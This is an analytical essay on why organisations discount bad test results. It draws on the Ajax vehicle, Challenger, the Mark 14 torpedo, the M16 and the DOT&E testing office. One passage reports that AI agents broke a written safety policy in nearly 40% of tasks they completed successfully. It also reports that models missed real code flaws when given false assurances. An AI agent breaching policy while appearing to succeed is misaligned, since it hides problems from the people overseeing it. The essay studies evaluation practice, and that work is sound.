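Luke Pollard, the minister responsible, had asked specifically whether the Ajax vehicle was safe. Pollard (2025) told Parliament in *Ajax Vehicles* that the heads of the Army and of defence procurement had assured him in writing that it was, and a note with their letter described it as "demonstrably safe to operate".

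In December 2019 DE&S and General Dynamics signed a safety case, the formal argument that a system is safe, with an unusual qualification. They accepted that the evidence did not fully show that Ajax was safe by design, but argued that crews could operate it safely if they kept within certain limits. That claim depends on whether ordinary crews can keep within the limits during real use.

### Eight days on Salisbury Plain

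Exercise Titan Storm was meant as training but served as a kind of operational test. The Army stopped it after eight days. Pollard (2025) reported that around 30 people had noise and vibration symptoms on 22 November. Forces News' *Army blames Ajax safety incident on armoured vehicle not being operated properly* mentions soldiers vomiting and shaking. Later counts were 33 or 35 because two of the 35 turned out to have symptoms unrelated to Ajax, as Markson (2026) explains in *‘Angry is an understatement’: Ajax SRO removed following ministerial review*.

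In January 2026 Pollard withdrew Ajax's ready status, and the Army appointed an interim head of the programme. A review of the advice to ministers had found it accurate to call Ajax safe to operate. But officials had left out much of what they knew about the combined risks, especially the programme's history and injuries from vibration. A minister who read only that the vehicle was safe could not tell how much its safety depended on how crews used it.

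Lieutenant General Anna-Lee Reilly, a senior officer at DE&S, told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that crews had not operated and maintained their Ajax vehicles within specification. She said the Army's investigators had found Ajax safe when crews kept to the specification, and she denied that commanders had been wilfully ignorant. She added that track tension changes as a vehicle crosses country, that the soldiers had been aboard for a long time, and that crews would in future check the tracks whenever they stopped.

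Her account is technically plausible, since a loose track makes more noise and anyone can misuse a good machine. It is a weaker defence of the declaration, because soldiers on operations will also spend long periods driving the vehicle across country. If they can't keep it within its specification for eight days of training, the Army has learned something about the vehicle as well as its crews. Pollard (2026) told Parliament in April that the Army's investigation had found a combination of factors rather than a single cause. The ministry has since decided to pay for improvements, including an automatic track tensioner that would take over part of the crew's job of keeping the vehicle within specification.

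### The Simcock Review

Jonathan Simcock, a former head of the government's major projects authority, then examined the events leading up to the declaration, and the ministry published his review on 30 November 2026. Felstead (2026), in *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*, quotes his finding that the vehicle's quality had been "well short of what would have been required for deployment on actual operations". Faults in design and construction made the vehicles unreliable and hard to operate and maintain. This undercuts Reilly's explanation, since crews can hardly be blamed for poorly maintaining a vehicle that is difficult to maintain.

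Simcock qualifies his verdict with the words "with hindsight", but much was known beforehand. *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* (Lynch, 2026) reports that soldiers had raised problems and their superiors had not listened. According to Felstead, Pollard took the unusual step of asking five senior people, including the head of the Army, about the safety risk the day before the declaration. They reassured him that the problems were in the past.

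Simcock found no evidence that leaders knowingly concealed safety concerns from ministers, according to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026). He blamed optimism, poor communication, and failures to listen and to check. The finding is credible because it matches Sheldon's, which drew on thousands of pages of documents and many interviews three years earlier. But it concerns only what leaders told ministers, not whether anyone knew of the danger. In late 2019 the trials unit had written that the Army would "knowingly expose soldiers to what we believe to be excessive vibration".

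Simcock remarked that many of the shortcomings he found had been evident to Sheldon, even though the programme's leadership had changed completely since then. If a few careless or dishonest people had caused the trouble in 2020, replacing them should have helped more than it did. The new leaders also had Sheldon's 24 recommendations, several of which were about listening to junior staff and passing on bad news.

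The Army has accepted the criticism. Lieutenant General Zac Stenning, who commands its land forces, said "we did not listen well enough". General Dynamics told a newspaper that the £2.2 billion the ministry added to the budget that day funds a long-term contract to maintain and upgrade the fleet. The company is running a programme to improve the vehicles' quality and reports on it to Pollard's office every 30 days. Limited training has resumed, and Pollard has promised to base the next steps on evidence, not "artificial timelines".

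## Why do the people who own a test discount its bad results?

The people who ran the torpedo, M16 and Ajax programmes wanted their equipment to work and could have used bad test results to fix it, but they often discounted those results. Social scientists have proposed several explanations, and economists have worked out when an organisation can gain by staying silent.

### Builders as judges

In his 1972 essay "The Self-Evaluating Organization", the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky imagined an organisation that constantly studied its own programmes and changed or abolished those that did not work. He began by thinking it was bad that organisations didn't do this, and ended up wondering why any of them ever did. Evaluators ask whether an activity achieves its objective, but the organisation has staff and clients who depend on the activity itself. An organisation can put its evaluators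 in a separate unit, but then the changes they propose burden the people lower down.

Newport fits this explanation well. The station designed the Mark 14's depth control, supplied the recorder that checked it, and trusted the recorder when shots through nets gave different depths. The German TVA likewise rejected nearly all criticism from the separate trials command. But builders sometimes report faults in their own weapons. In 1939 Newport told the Bureau of Ordnance that the magnetic exploder was firing early, and the TVA carried out the net shots that exposed its torpedoes' depth error.

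A buyer that has planned its future around a system can be as reluctant as the builder to hear that it doesn't work. DE&S, the British procurement body that bought Ajax, relied on the manufacturer's calculator even after government scientists had questioned it.

### Bad news on its way up

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, describe how employees throughout an organisation can come to withhold information about problems. They attribute this partly to managers' fear of criticism and partly to beliefs that managers rarely state, such as that staff are self-interested or that disagreement is unhealthy. Managers who think this way seldom ask for opinions and react badly to the ones they get, so their staff decide that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

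Staff may also overestimate the danger of speaking up. If someone objects to a plan and later misses a promotion, colleagues may connect the two events even if they were unrelated. Senior managers may take the staff's silence as agreement.

The evidence that people keep quiet at work is fairly good. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of an article by Morrison and Milliken, cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. Morrison and Milliken also interviewed working MBA students, 85% of whom had at some time felt unable to raise a concern. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* gives the same percentage for a study of 40 employees that Morrison and Milliken published with a colleague in 2003, so the two 85% figures may come from the same interviews.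 None of these figures shows how often people kept quiet about something dangerous.

Ajax is the clearest case so far of people keeping quiet about problems, because staff saw reporting a problem to their superiors as a sign of failure. Oskar Wehr also kept quiet, but he ran the TVA, so a junior's nervousness doesn't explain his silence.

The American submariners complained loudly for a year and a half, so silence can't explain why the Bureau discounted their reports. Morrison and Milliken offer another explanation, which is that people often dismiss unwelcome feedback as inaccurate or attack its source, and find it less credible when it comes from subordinates. The Bureau blamed the submarine captains' aim, and Army investigators in Vietnam blamed soldiers for not cleaning their rifles.

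### Challenger and the shifting standard

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Each of its two solid-fuel booster rockets was built from segments stacked end to end, and rubber rings called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap, and one of the joints leaked.

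The evening before Challenger launched, with a forecast of 22°F (-5.5°C), 34 people in three places discussed the launch by telephone, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching. Their managers supported them at first, but reversed the advice after NASA challenged it.

The Challenger engineers had more data than they showed NASA's managers, although Hond (2025) writes in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the engineers did not have enough to persuade the managers. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found heat damage to O-rings on all four of the coldest earlier flights but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. Nobody set out the figures this way the night before the launch. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights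 would all be among the seven with damage would have been about one in 300.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about ten years reconstructing how NASA decided to launch Challenger. She found from the documents that when engineers saw signs of danger in the joints, NASA officially acknowledged the problem, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched again. Each review compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, not with the original standard, so the limit gradually moved a long way without anyone deciding to move it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 book, says she rejected the explanation of "amoral calculation", in which managers under pressure of time and money knowingly overrode the engineers.

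Hond reports that engineers added heat-resistant putty to the joints and that NASA came to see the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning safely. But the shuttle had flown only 24 times before *Challenger*'s last flight, and a vehicle with a 4% chance of disaster on every flight would complete 24 flights safely more than a third of the time (0.96 to the power of 24 is 0.38).

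According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, the dominant explanation for the decision before Vaughan's book was groupthink, in which members of a close group suppress their doubts and stereotype outsiders. Some facts fit this theory, since the engineers who objected worked for an outside company and NASA had never lost anyone in flight. But groupthink explains one bad meeting better than it explains years of accepted damage. The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a more serious objection to Vaughan's account in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, where he said he thought her emphasis on culture played down the power that managers had used against the engineers.

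Perrow has a point about the night before the launch. Normalisation explains why NASA kept flying with damaged O-rings, but that night the people who knew the O-rings best explicitly advised against launching in such cold. The two readings are compatible because years of treating O-ring damage as normal made it easier for managers to override the engineers. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's summary of Vaughan's book, also presents her causes as working alongside schedule pressure.

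Normalisation hardly applies to Newport's depth tests, because the recorder showed the right depth, so the staff had few anomalies to accept. It fits Ajax much better. Those trials went ahead on condition that crews could stop if they felt symptoms, which in practice replaced a measured limit with a soldier's own sense of feeling unwell.

### Money spent and dates promised

A sunk cost is money that an organisation has already spent and can't recover. Suppose a programme has spent £4 billion and needs another £1 billion to finish equipment worth £2 billion. It should finish, because the equipment is worth twice what it still has to pay. If a test then shows that the equipment will be worth only £500 million, the programme should stop. A manager who carries on to avoid "wasting" the £4 billion is making a mistake, and disputing the test is the easiest way to avoid facing that mistake.

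The wish to protect future funding can also lead people to discount bad results. Acquisition Talk's *Has program budgeting failed the world over?* (2020) quotes a 1978 article in which Wildavsky criticised budgets that assign money to objectives instead of to general items such as staff and supplies. Under such a budget, he argued, a government can't easily abandon an objective without also abandoning the organisation funded to pursue it. Engineers who report a fatal flaw may therefore be putting their own jobs at risk. Wanting to keep a job is rational, unlike concern for sunk costs, so teaching managers about the sunk-cost mistake won't remove this motive.

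Deadlines also make people unwilling to believe bad results. A manager who delays a programme has to explain the delay at once, whereas the equipment may not fail until years later, when somebody else is in charge. This helps explain why the Army sent ball-powder ammunition to Vietnam and why the Ajax programme kept a target date that its own director expected it to miss.

Schedule pressure is a poor explanation for the torpedo faults. Newport had most of the 1930s, in peacetime, to check its recorder. Wehr rushed the TVA's new depth spring through, but he had time for the extra tests his engineer wanted.

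### Secrecy

Secrecy mainly keeps away outsiders who might persuade a test's owners to take it seriously. It gives the owners themselves little reason to disbelieve the test. The best example is the American magnetic exploder, which the Navy hid even from the crews who would fire it. The 1939 warning about improper tests therefore stayed with the Bureau and Newport, and no submariner could ask what they had done about it.

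Groups within an organisation can also keep information from each other. According to AHRQ PSNet, Vaughan found that knowledge at NASA was scattered among separate groups, which tended to be secretive. On Ajax, DE&S similarly discouraged government scientists from taking their technical concerns directly to the Army's safety team. But the M16's problems were known, and soldiers still had to use rifles that jammed for years, so outsiders can help only if someone has to act on what they find.

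### What silence reveals

Most of the explanations so far concern people who fail to hear or believe a bad result. Economists have studied a simpler case, in which a seller knows exactly how good a product is and decides whether to tell the buyer. The seller can stay silent but can't lie, perhaps because the buyer can check any claim later.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The buyer can't see inside but knows that the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three". Likewise, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller can't gain by being vague and so reveals the true number.

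The same reasoning applies to a developer whose test gives a system a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Suppose at first only developers with scores above 80 publish. The rest then average 40, so a developer with 60 would do better to publish than to let people assume 40. Once everyone above 40 publishes, the rest average 20, and so on. Economists call this unravelling, and it ends when even the worst developers have nothing to gain from silence.

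Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result but shows how much it depends on the buyer's knowledge. In effect, the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's many test results, so the seller reports the best ones. A buyer who knows this can allow for it, but only by knowing how many results there were. If a developer runs nine tests whose scores are random, with every score from 0 to 100 equally likely, the best score will average 90. A buyer who thinks the developer ran only one test will be badly misled. So it matters that the Bureau's official history mentions only the successful shot of 1926, and that the TVA's Paul Schreiber allegedly recorded only the last, successful shot for each magnetic pistol.

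### When bad results can hide

Unravelling stops if the audience doesn't know whether the developer has a result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information whose release would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. He answered that some managers have nothing to report and can't prove it, so those with bad news can stay silent and pass for them.

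The score example shows how much a developer can hide. Let q be the probability that the developer holds a result. If it holds none, the audience's best guess at the score is the average, 50. If it holds one, it publishes any score above some threshold T and hides the rest, which average T/2. The audience therefore values silence at a weighted average of the two:

value of silence = [(1 − q) × 50 + q × (T/100) × (T/2)] / [(1 − q) + q × (T/100)]

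A developer whose score is exactly T must be indifferent between publishing and hiding, so the value of silence must equal T. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, derives this condition for any distribution of scores and proves that there is only one such threshold, always below the average. For scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the solution is

T = 100s / (1 + s), where s = √(1 − q)

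| Chance that the developer holds a result | It hides scores below | Share of silent developers who are hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

As the audience becomes surer that a test took place, it grows more suspicious of silence, and developers hide less. This suspicion also hurts honest developers that have no result to report. When there is a 50% chance that a developer has run a test, the best guess for one that hasn't is 50, but the audience values every silent developer at 41 because some are hiding bad scores. A developer that hides a score of 10 therefore gains 31 points.

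Publishing a result can also harm the developer, for example by helping a competitor or an enemy. Smith shows that this stops the unravelling even when everyone knows that the developer has a result. If scores are evenly spread and publishing does the developer as much harm as losing c points, the developer hides every score below 2c, so with a harm of 10 points it hides every score below 20. A navy at war can honestly say that announcing its torpedoes don't work would help the enemy, which is a reason to keep the result from the public but not from its submarine captains.

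The model fits the German depth tests of 1939 quite well. The Torpedo Inspectorate apparently didn't know that the TVA had fired the new round of net shots in May, so it had no reason to be suspicious of the TVA's silence. The model fits Newport badly because it assumes that developers believe their own bad results, and Newport's staff trusted their recorder instead.

Its predictions about companies are also imperfect. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than such models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits. Even a legal duty to disclose may not ensure that companies do so. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that they still weigh the cost of complying against the penalty for getting caught.

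### Which explanations need bad faith?

Test owners act in bad faith if they believe a bad result and try to stop other people from learning of it or believing it. Neither Wildavsky's conflict between evaluation and organisation nor the normalisation of deviance requires bad faith. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan concludes that the launch was a disastrous mistake and not misconduct. Organisational silence requires somebody to know about a problem and keep quiet, but that person is often afraid, and the managers who never hear of the problem aren't hiding anything. Schedule pressure and secrecy can lead to either honest mistakes or bad faith.

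Only the disclosure model assumes that the owner deliberately withholds a result it believes, and even then the owner does not lie. Some evaluators think such behaviour is common. Lempert (2010), in the *Journal of MultiDisciplinary Evaluation*, describes evaluations whose real purpose is to serve as "an advertisement for more money and power for the administrators".

Honest and dishonest discounting can look the same from outside, since in both cases the organisation disputes the result and carries on. The best way to tell them apart is to compare what people said with what they did in private. Someone who sincerely thinks a result is wrong won't quietly take precautions in case it is right. Wehr took such a precaution in October 1939 when he recommended a fixed depth setting, so he evidently believed the net shots. The officials who let Colt use the original powder in acceptance tests also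 knew that ball powder made a difference, though they may have thought that a flawed rifle was better than none.

There is no comparable evidence against Newport. Its staff entered the recorder's readings in the torpedoes' logs, and nothing suggests that they privately believed what the nets showed. The evidence on Ajax is mixed. The trials unit plainly believed its own warnings, but Simcock found no evidence that leaders knowingly concealed safety concerns from ministers.

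An organisation's reaction when outsiders learn that it has run a test is another clue to whether it honestly doubts a bad result or is hiding it. In Dye's model, a developer that has been hiding bad results starts to publish more of them, because its silence now looks suspicious. An honest doubter has no such reason to change, since it would show people the result from the start and explain what was wrong with it. The Bureau argued openly with Lockwood about the trim of his test torpedoes, which looks like honest doubt, however stubborn. Wehr kept quiet about the net shots, even when asked, and never argued that they were wrong.

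## When is it reasonable to doubt a bad result or to field a flawed system?

Newport's staff sincerely doubted the net test results, and such doubt is often correct because tests do go wrong. A weapon with a known fault can also be better than none. Anyone judging these organisations now has the unfair advantage of knowing what happened next.

### How many bad readings are enough?

Suppose a bureau is 95% sure that its torpedo's depth control is sound. It fires a torpedo through a net. If the control is faulty, the net gives a "deep" reading 90% of the time. If the control is sound, the net still gives one 20% of the time, because of currents or careless measurement. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance of a fault after one deep reading:

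P(fault | deep) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.19

After one deep reading, the bureau would be right to think its torpedo was probably sound. If the errors in the readings are independent, each further deep reading multiplies the odds of a fault by 4.5 (0.9 divided by 0.2). Two deep readings raise the chance of a fault to 52%, and three to 83%.

Errors in net readings are not always independent. *Torpedoes* mentions that the distance from the top of a net to a given strand was different in the water than on the ground. If staff used measurements made on land, their readings could all be wrong in the same direction. In the extreme case, where one flaw in the net determines every reading, the second and third shots add no information and the chance of a fault stays at 19%.

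To settle this, the bureau needs a different kind of measurement, not more torpedoes fired through the same net. Suppose a second method makes errors unrelated to the net's, detects 90% of faults and gives a deep reading for only 2% of sound torpedoes. One deep reading would raise the chance of a fault from 19% to 91%, and one normal reading would lower it to about 2%. The Naval Submarine League history lists soft targets as an alternative to nets. Correcting a suspected flaw in the original method also helps. Lockwood did this at Frenchman Bay when he modified his exercise heads to meet the bureau's objection.

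A 19% chance of a fault is a good reason to make that measurement quickly. Before Lockwood's first tests, the Pacific submarines fired more than 800 torpedoes, which cost about $10,000 each. Without counting the danger to the crews, a 19% chance of wasting them all amounts to an expected loss of about $1.5 million, far more than a few exercise shots would have cost.

A lot also depends on whether the bureau has good grounds for its initial confidence. Newport trusted its depth control largely because the recorder agreed with it, but the recorder had almost the same error. A bureau that disregarded that evidence and started at 50% would reach 82% after a single deep reading.

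### Checking only the bad news

Scientists often doubt results they did not expect. In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004) analysed 12 meetings at three leading molecular biology laboratories, where researchers discussed 417 results, 223 of which contradicted their predictions. The researchers first blamed the method, for example a wrong incubation temperature, for 196 of the 223. They followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and 84 appeared again.

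The researchers' doubt was reasonable, since about 45% of the surprising results they followed up did not recur. In interviews, they indicated that they knew how often experiments go wrong. But they followed up most of the surprises and changed their minds when a result recurred. For the 84 results that recurred, they offered 51 explanations that involved their theories and 33 that blamed the method.

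The 194 results that matched the researchers' predictions, by contrast, typically led straight to the next experiment. Some were presumably wrong too, but the researchers had much less reason to look for the mistakes. Edge's *Blind Analysis*, an essay on how scientists guard against bias, warns that this habit exposes errors in one category of measurements and leaves them hidden in another.

Suppose a station tests 100 designs, half of them faulty, and its test gives the wrong answer one time in five. It will wrongly fail 10 sound designs and wrongly pass 10 faulty ones. If the staff recheck every failure and correct every mistake, they pass the 10 sound designs and halve the number of errors. But every remaining error is a faulty design that passed. The staff may also become more confident in their judgement, because every bad result they overturned was wrong.

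In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly distinguishes this kind of selective checking from dogmatism. A dogmatist reasons that if a belief is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, and therefore ignores that evidence. This is a mistake because the new evidence may remove the justification for the belief. Dogmatism also makes the conclusion depend on which evidence arrived first. A dogmatic station that had used nets for years before acquiring a recorder would dismiss the recorder instead.

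According to Kelly, people in experiments usually pay more attention to evidence against their views than to evidence for them, and so find more of its flaws. The philosopher Kevin Dorst, quoted in MIT News, also thinks that people scrutinise information selectively, and argues that they can come to disagree more without being irrational. This is a fair defence of one person with limited time, but a weaker one of an organisation, which can assign somebody to look for flaws in its good results.

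Controlled experiments on AI systems show that accepting reassuring information unchecked can cause real flaws to be missed. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from a code-analysis program, some of which were false. When a note wrongly said that a safety check was present, the models' detection rate for real flaws was up to 19 percentage points lower than when they had true notes about the same operations. False alarms, which said a check was missing when it was there, never significantly lowered the models' accuracy. The models disputed these alarms much more often than the false assurances, and in many cases they looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

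Instructions to be more careful did not reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate step raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but a second model's gain was only about half as large and could have been due to chance.

Successful tests of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, can also hide problems. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study of agents that managed code repositories and handled online shopping under a written safety policy. The agents broke the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully. A tester who examined only the failed tasks would have missed these breaches.

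One remedy is blind analysis, which is common in particle physics and cosmology. A computer or a colleague shifts the data by a hidden amount or scrambles the labels, and the researchers finish checking their methods before they see the real result. PsyPost's *‘Blind analysis’ could reduce bias in social science, biology research* (2015) quotes the physicist Saul Perlmutter as saying that this makes people look for errors whether or not the result is surprising.

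The staff at Newport could have decided whether the net was hanging properly before anyone told them the torpedo's depth setting or the recorder's reading. They could still have rejected a badly hung net, but not because its depth measurement contradicted the recorder's.

Medical researchers once objected that blinding might stop a team from noticing that patients were in danger. Robert MacCoun, who with Perlmutter proposed using blinding more widely, told Stanford News (2015) that a separate monitoring team could see the real data. Blinding can't correct a bad instrument, which is a more serious limit for weapons testing. Newport's tapes would still have been wrong if blinded analysts had read them.

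### When a flawed system beats none

An organisation may also believe a bad result and decide that its users are still better off with the system. Suppose a repair would take six months. Fielding the system now makes sense if

B > pH + W

where B is the benefit a sound system would bring in those six months, compared with the best alternative, and p is the probability that the system is faulty. H is what the fault would cost in that time, including the lost benefit, and W is anything else the organisation would gain by waiting, such as not having to recall equipment for repair.

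Telling users about the fault mainly reduces H, because they can work around it or avoid the most dangerous uses. Suppose that B is 10, W is 1, and H is 40 if users know nothing but only 10 if they know about the fault. The probabilities from the net example then give these costs to set against the benefit of 10:

| Independent deep readings | Chance of a fault | Cost without a warning | Cost with a warning |
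|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 52% | 21.6 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 83% | 34.1 | 9.3 |

Without a warning, the bureau should stop after the second deep reading, but with one it can justify fielding the torpedo even after the third. The costs are invented, but they show how a warning can make it right to field a system that is very probably faulty.

The Mark 10 torpedo, which ran four feet too deep, is a real example of a flawed system that was reasonable to field. The Navy's R- and S-class submarines could not fire the longer Mark 14, so withdrawing the Mark 10 would have left them with little to fire. The Bureau sent its warning in January 1942 without waiting for a fix, when captains had fired very few Mark 10s in the war. Setting the torpedo shallower removed most of the harm and had almost no drawback for the captains.

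The Naval Submarine League history attributes the error mainly to the difference between exercise heads and warheads, which would have affected every torpedo in much the same way. If the error had varied at random from shot to shot, no single correction could have cancelled it. The Mark 10 also had a simple contact exploder, so captains did not also have to worry about a magnetic trigger. The Bureau kept making the torpedo until the summer of 1943, when a shortened Mark 14 replaced it.

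*Torpedoes* defends the Mark 14 on similar grounds, saying that it produced better results than British or German torpedoes even before the Bureau corrected its depth. If the comparison relied on captains' claimed hits, it was probably too favourable to the Mark 14. Even if the comparison is right, it justifies only keeping the torpedo in service, not delaying the warning, because a captain who knew about the error could sink more ships with the same torpedo.

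A warning might make a system less useful if its users lose confidence in it. According to *Torpedoes*, once submariners distrusted a weapon, persuading them to accept an improvement was about as hard as making one. But that distrust followed a long dispute over faults that the Bureau had been slow to admit, and the prompt notice about the Mark 10 caused no such trouble.

### Judging with the answer in hand

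Hindsight makes these decisions look easier than they were. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) explains that people often don't realise how much seeing an event has changed their view of the world, so they think it was more likely beforehand than it really was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff introduced the standard experiments in 1975, but attempts to repeat his work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, with 890 participants and a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, and two failures.

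In *Hindsight Bias*, one of the failures, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no difference between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome. The other failure may have used the same participants, because both studies also measured depressive symptoms and have nearly identical summaries.

The evidence is firmer for outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports it in a series of experiments, the first with only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of that first experiment with 692. Each participant read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it.

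By these figures the operation was a good bet, since a 92% chance of 15 more years is worth 13.8 years on average, against 10 without it. Yet participants who read that it had failed rated the decision to operate 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations lower than those who read that it had succeeded, depending on whether the patient or his doctor had decided. Even people who said that outcomes should not count showed the bias.

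The outcome can still be useful evidence. Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that an observer who learns what happened also learns something about what the people involved probably knew and how strongly their evidence pointed to that outcome. Wittlin notes in *Hindsight Evidence* that a bad outcome can indicate a bad decision. This reasoning applies well to Newport, because its engineers must have seen and heard much that is not in any written history, but less well to the heart operation, because the story gave participants the relevant odds. Hedden also accepts that people can revise their judgement too far.

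Another problem with histories is that they mostly describe disasters. In 100 cases like the first example, where a single net reading suggests a fault, about 19 of the torpedoes are faulty and 81 are sound. If the organisations dismiss all 100 readings, historians may later write about the 19 failures and find an ignored warning in every one. Readers could easily conclude that dismissing a bad result is always a mistake, even though it was right in about 81 of these 100 cases.

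The laboratory study avoids this problem because Fugelsang and colleagues counted every result the researchers discussed, whatever happened later. Without a similar count for weapons, a collection of scandals can't show how often armed forces discount sound results, but it can show that a particular decision was bad. Newport, for example, had two instruments that disagreed and should have found out which one was wrong, regardless of the wartime misses.

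### Accepted or denied?

An organisation that says it has accepted a risk should be able to point to what it did at the time:

- It stated the fault and its likely size. "Four feet deeper than set" meets this standard. "Safe to operate" does not.
- It told the people who would bear the harm, in terms they could act on. Captains could adjust a Mark 10. Ajax crews had only a calculator that government scientists had questioned.
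- It compared the flawed system with what users would otherwise have had, not with a perfect system or with the embarrassment of a delay.
- It decided what further evidence would make it withdraw the system, and it collected that evidence. Without instruments in the Ajax vehicles, the Army could not know when crews had passed the legal limit.

Senior officials' knowledge of a risk is not enough to make it reasonable to field a flawed system. The officials who sent ball-powder ammunition to Vietnam in one sense accepted a known risk, but they accepted it on behalf of soldiers who could not choose their ammunition.

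## Does it help to take testing away from the developer?

In the 1960s the US Army tested the M16, held the results and decided what to do about them. Congress tried to separate those jobs in 1983 by creating the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon official whose office goes by the same abbreviation. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Congress acted after the M16 malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the office.

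GAO, Congress's audit office, supported the bill. In its testimony, *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*, it complained that the Pentagon's data sheets on new weapons left out test results and known weaknesses. It also thought special interests and long lead times led officials to give test results too little weight.

### What the office can and cannot do

The armed services still run their own operational tests, through agencies that represent the units that will use the weapon. DOT&E judges whether those tests are good enough. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) describes the sequence. While a weapon is in development, its managers write a master plan for testing, which DOT&E must approve. The service's test agency later writes a detailed plan for the main operational test, which cannot legally begin until DOT&E approves that plan too. Ordinary soldiers or sailors then use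 early production models while DOT&E's staff watch.

Before the Pentagon decides on full-rate production, DOT&E reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate, whether the weapon is effective (able to do its job in combat) and whether it is suitable (reliable, safe and easy enough to maintain). Reporting directly to Congress matters most. The German navy's separate trials command had no comparable channel, and the developer could reject the command's criticism without consequence.

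But DOT&E cannot stop a weapon. The Pentagon has to wait for the office's report, but can then go ahead however bad the findings are. In *Test and Evaluation* (1997), GAO concluded that the office could reduce the risk of inadequate testing but could not ensure that only proven systems went into full production. Troops may also receive a weapon during low-rate production, before the main test is over. The reform therefore makes it much harder to skip a test or hide its result, but the decision still rests with people who may badly want the weapon.

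### Sergeant York

The Sergeant York was a pair of radar-guided 40 mm guns on an old tank chassis, meant to protect armoured units from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. The Army committed to production in 1982. In spring 1985, soldiers used the gun in mock battles in California and later fired it at drones in New Mexico.

Jack Krings, the first head of DOT&E, reported that the gun had not adequately protected friendly forces in the mock battles and had broken down too often, but that it was better than the gun it was to replace. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, decided that the improvement wasn't worth the remaining cost, partly because Soviet helicopters could by then fire missiles from beyond the gun's range. He cancelled it in August 1985, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion.

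This is the reform's best-known success, and Weinberger deserves much of the credit for it. He disregarded the $1.8 billion already spent, which managers of troubled programmes often fail to do. Krings's report gave him good grounds for the decision, but Krings also reported that the gun was an improvement, so a secretary who wanted it could have cited the same report to continue the programme.

### Bradley and the live-fire law

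The Bradley is an armoured troop carrier that also holds fuel, cannon shells and anti-tank missiles, so a hit that pierces the armour can set off a much larger explosion inside. James Burton, an Air Force colonel working on weapons testing in the defence secretary's office, wanted the Army to fire Soviet-type weapons at Bradleys loaded as they would be in combat. The Army's ballistics laboratory preferred to test parts of the vehicle and calculate the rest with computer models. In *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), his account of the dispute, Burton accuses the Army of making early test shots look less dangerous, for example by filling fuel tanks with water.

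The laboratory had a scientific reason to load the Bradley with inert ammunition. If one burns out, engineers get a single result and lose most of the evidence of how it happened. With inert ammunition, they can trace each fragment and use the vehicle again. But a model can include only the kinds of damage its builders have thought of, and in this dispute the independent check on it was to fire at a few fully loaded vehicles.

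Burton won the argument but soon left the Air Force. In *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits*, POGO, an advocacy group that campaigns for independent testing, credits his tests with forcing the Army to improve the Bradley's armour and fire protection. In 1986 Congress made realistic live-fire tests a legal requirement for major weapons that carry crews, and DOT&E now oversees them. GAO later told Congress that a shortage of targets and continuing disputes between supporters of full-scale shots and supporters of computer models had slowed the tests.

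### Better tests

In 1988 GAO reviewed DOT&E's early oversight of tests on six weapons and found, according to a summary of *Weapons Testing* (1988), that it had made little difference to major production decisions. In the full study, *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting*, GAO also warned that the tests tended to make weapons look better than they were likely to be in combat.

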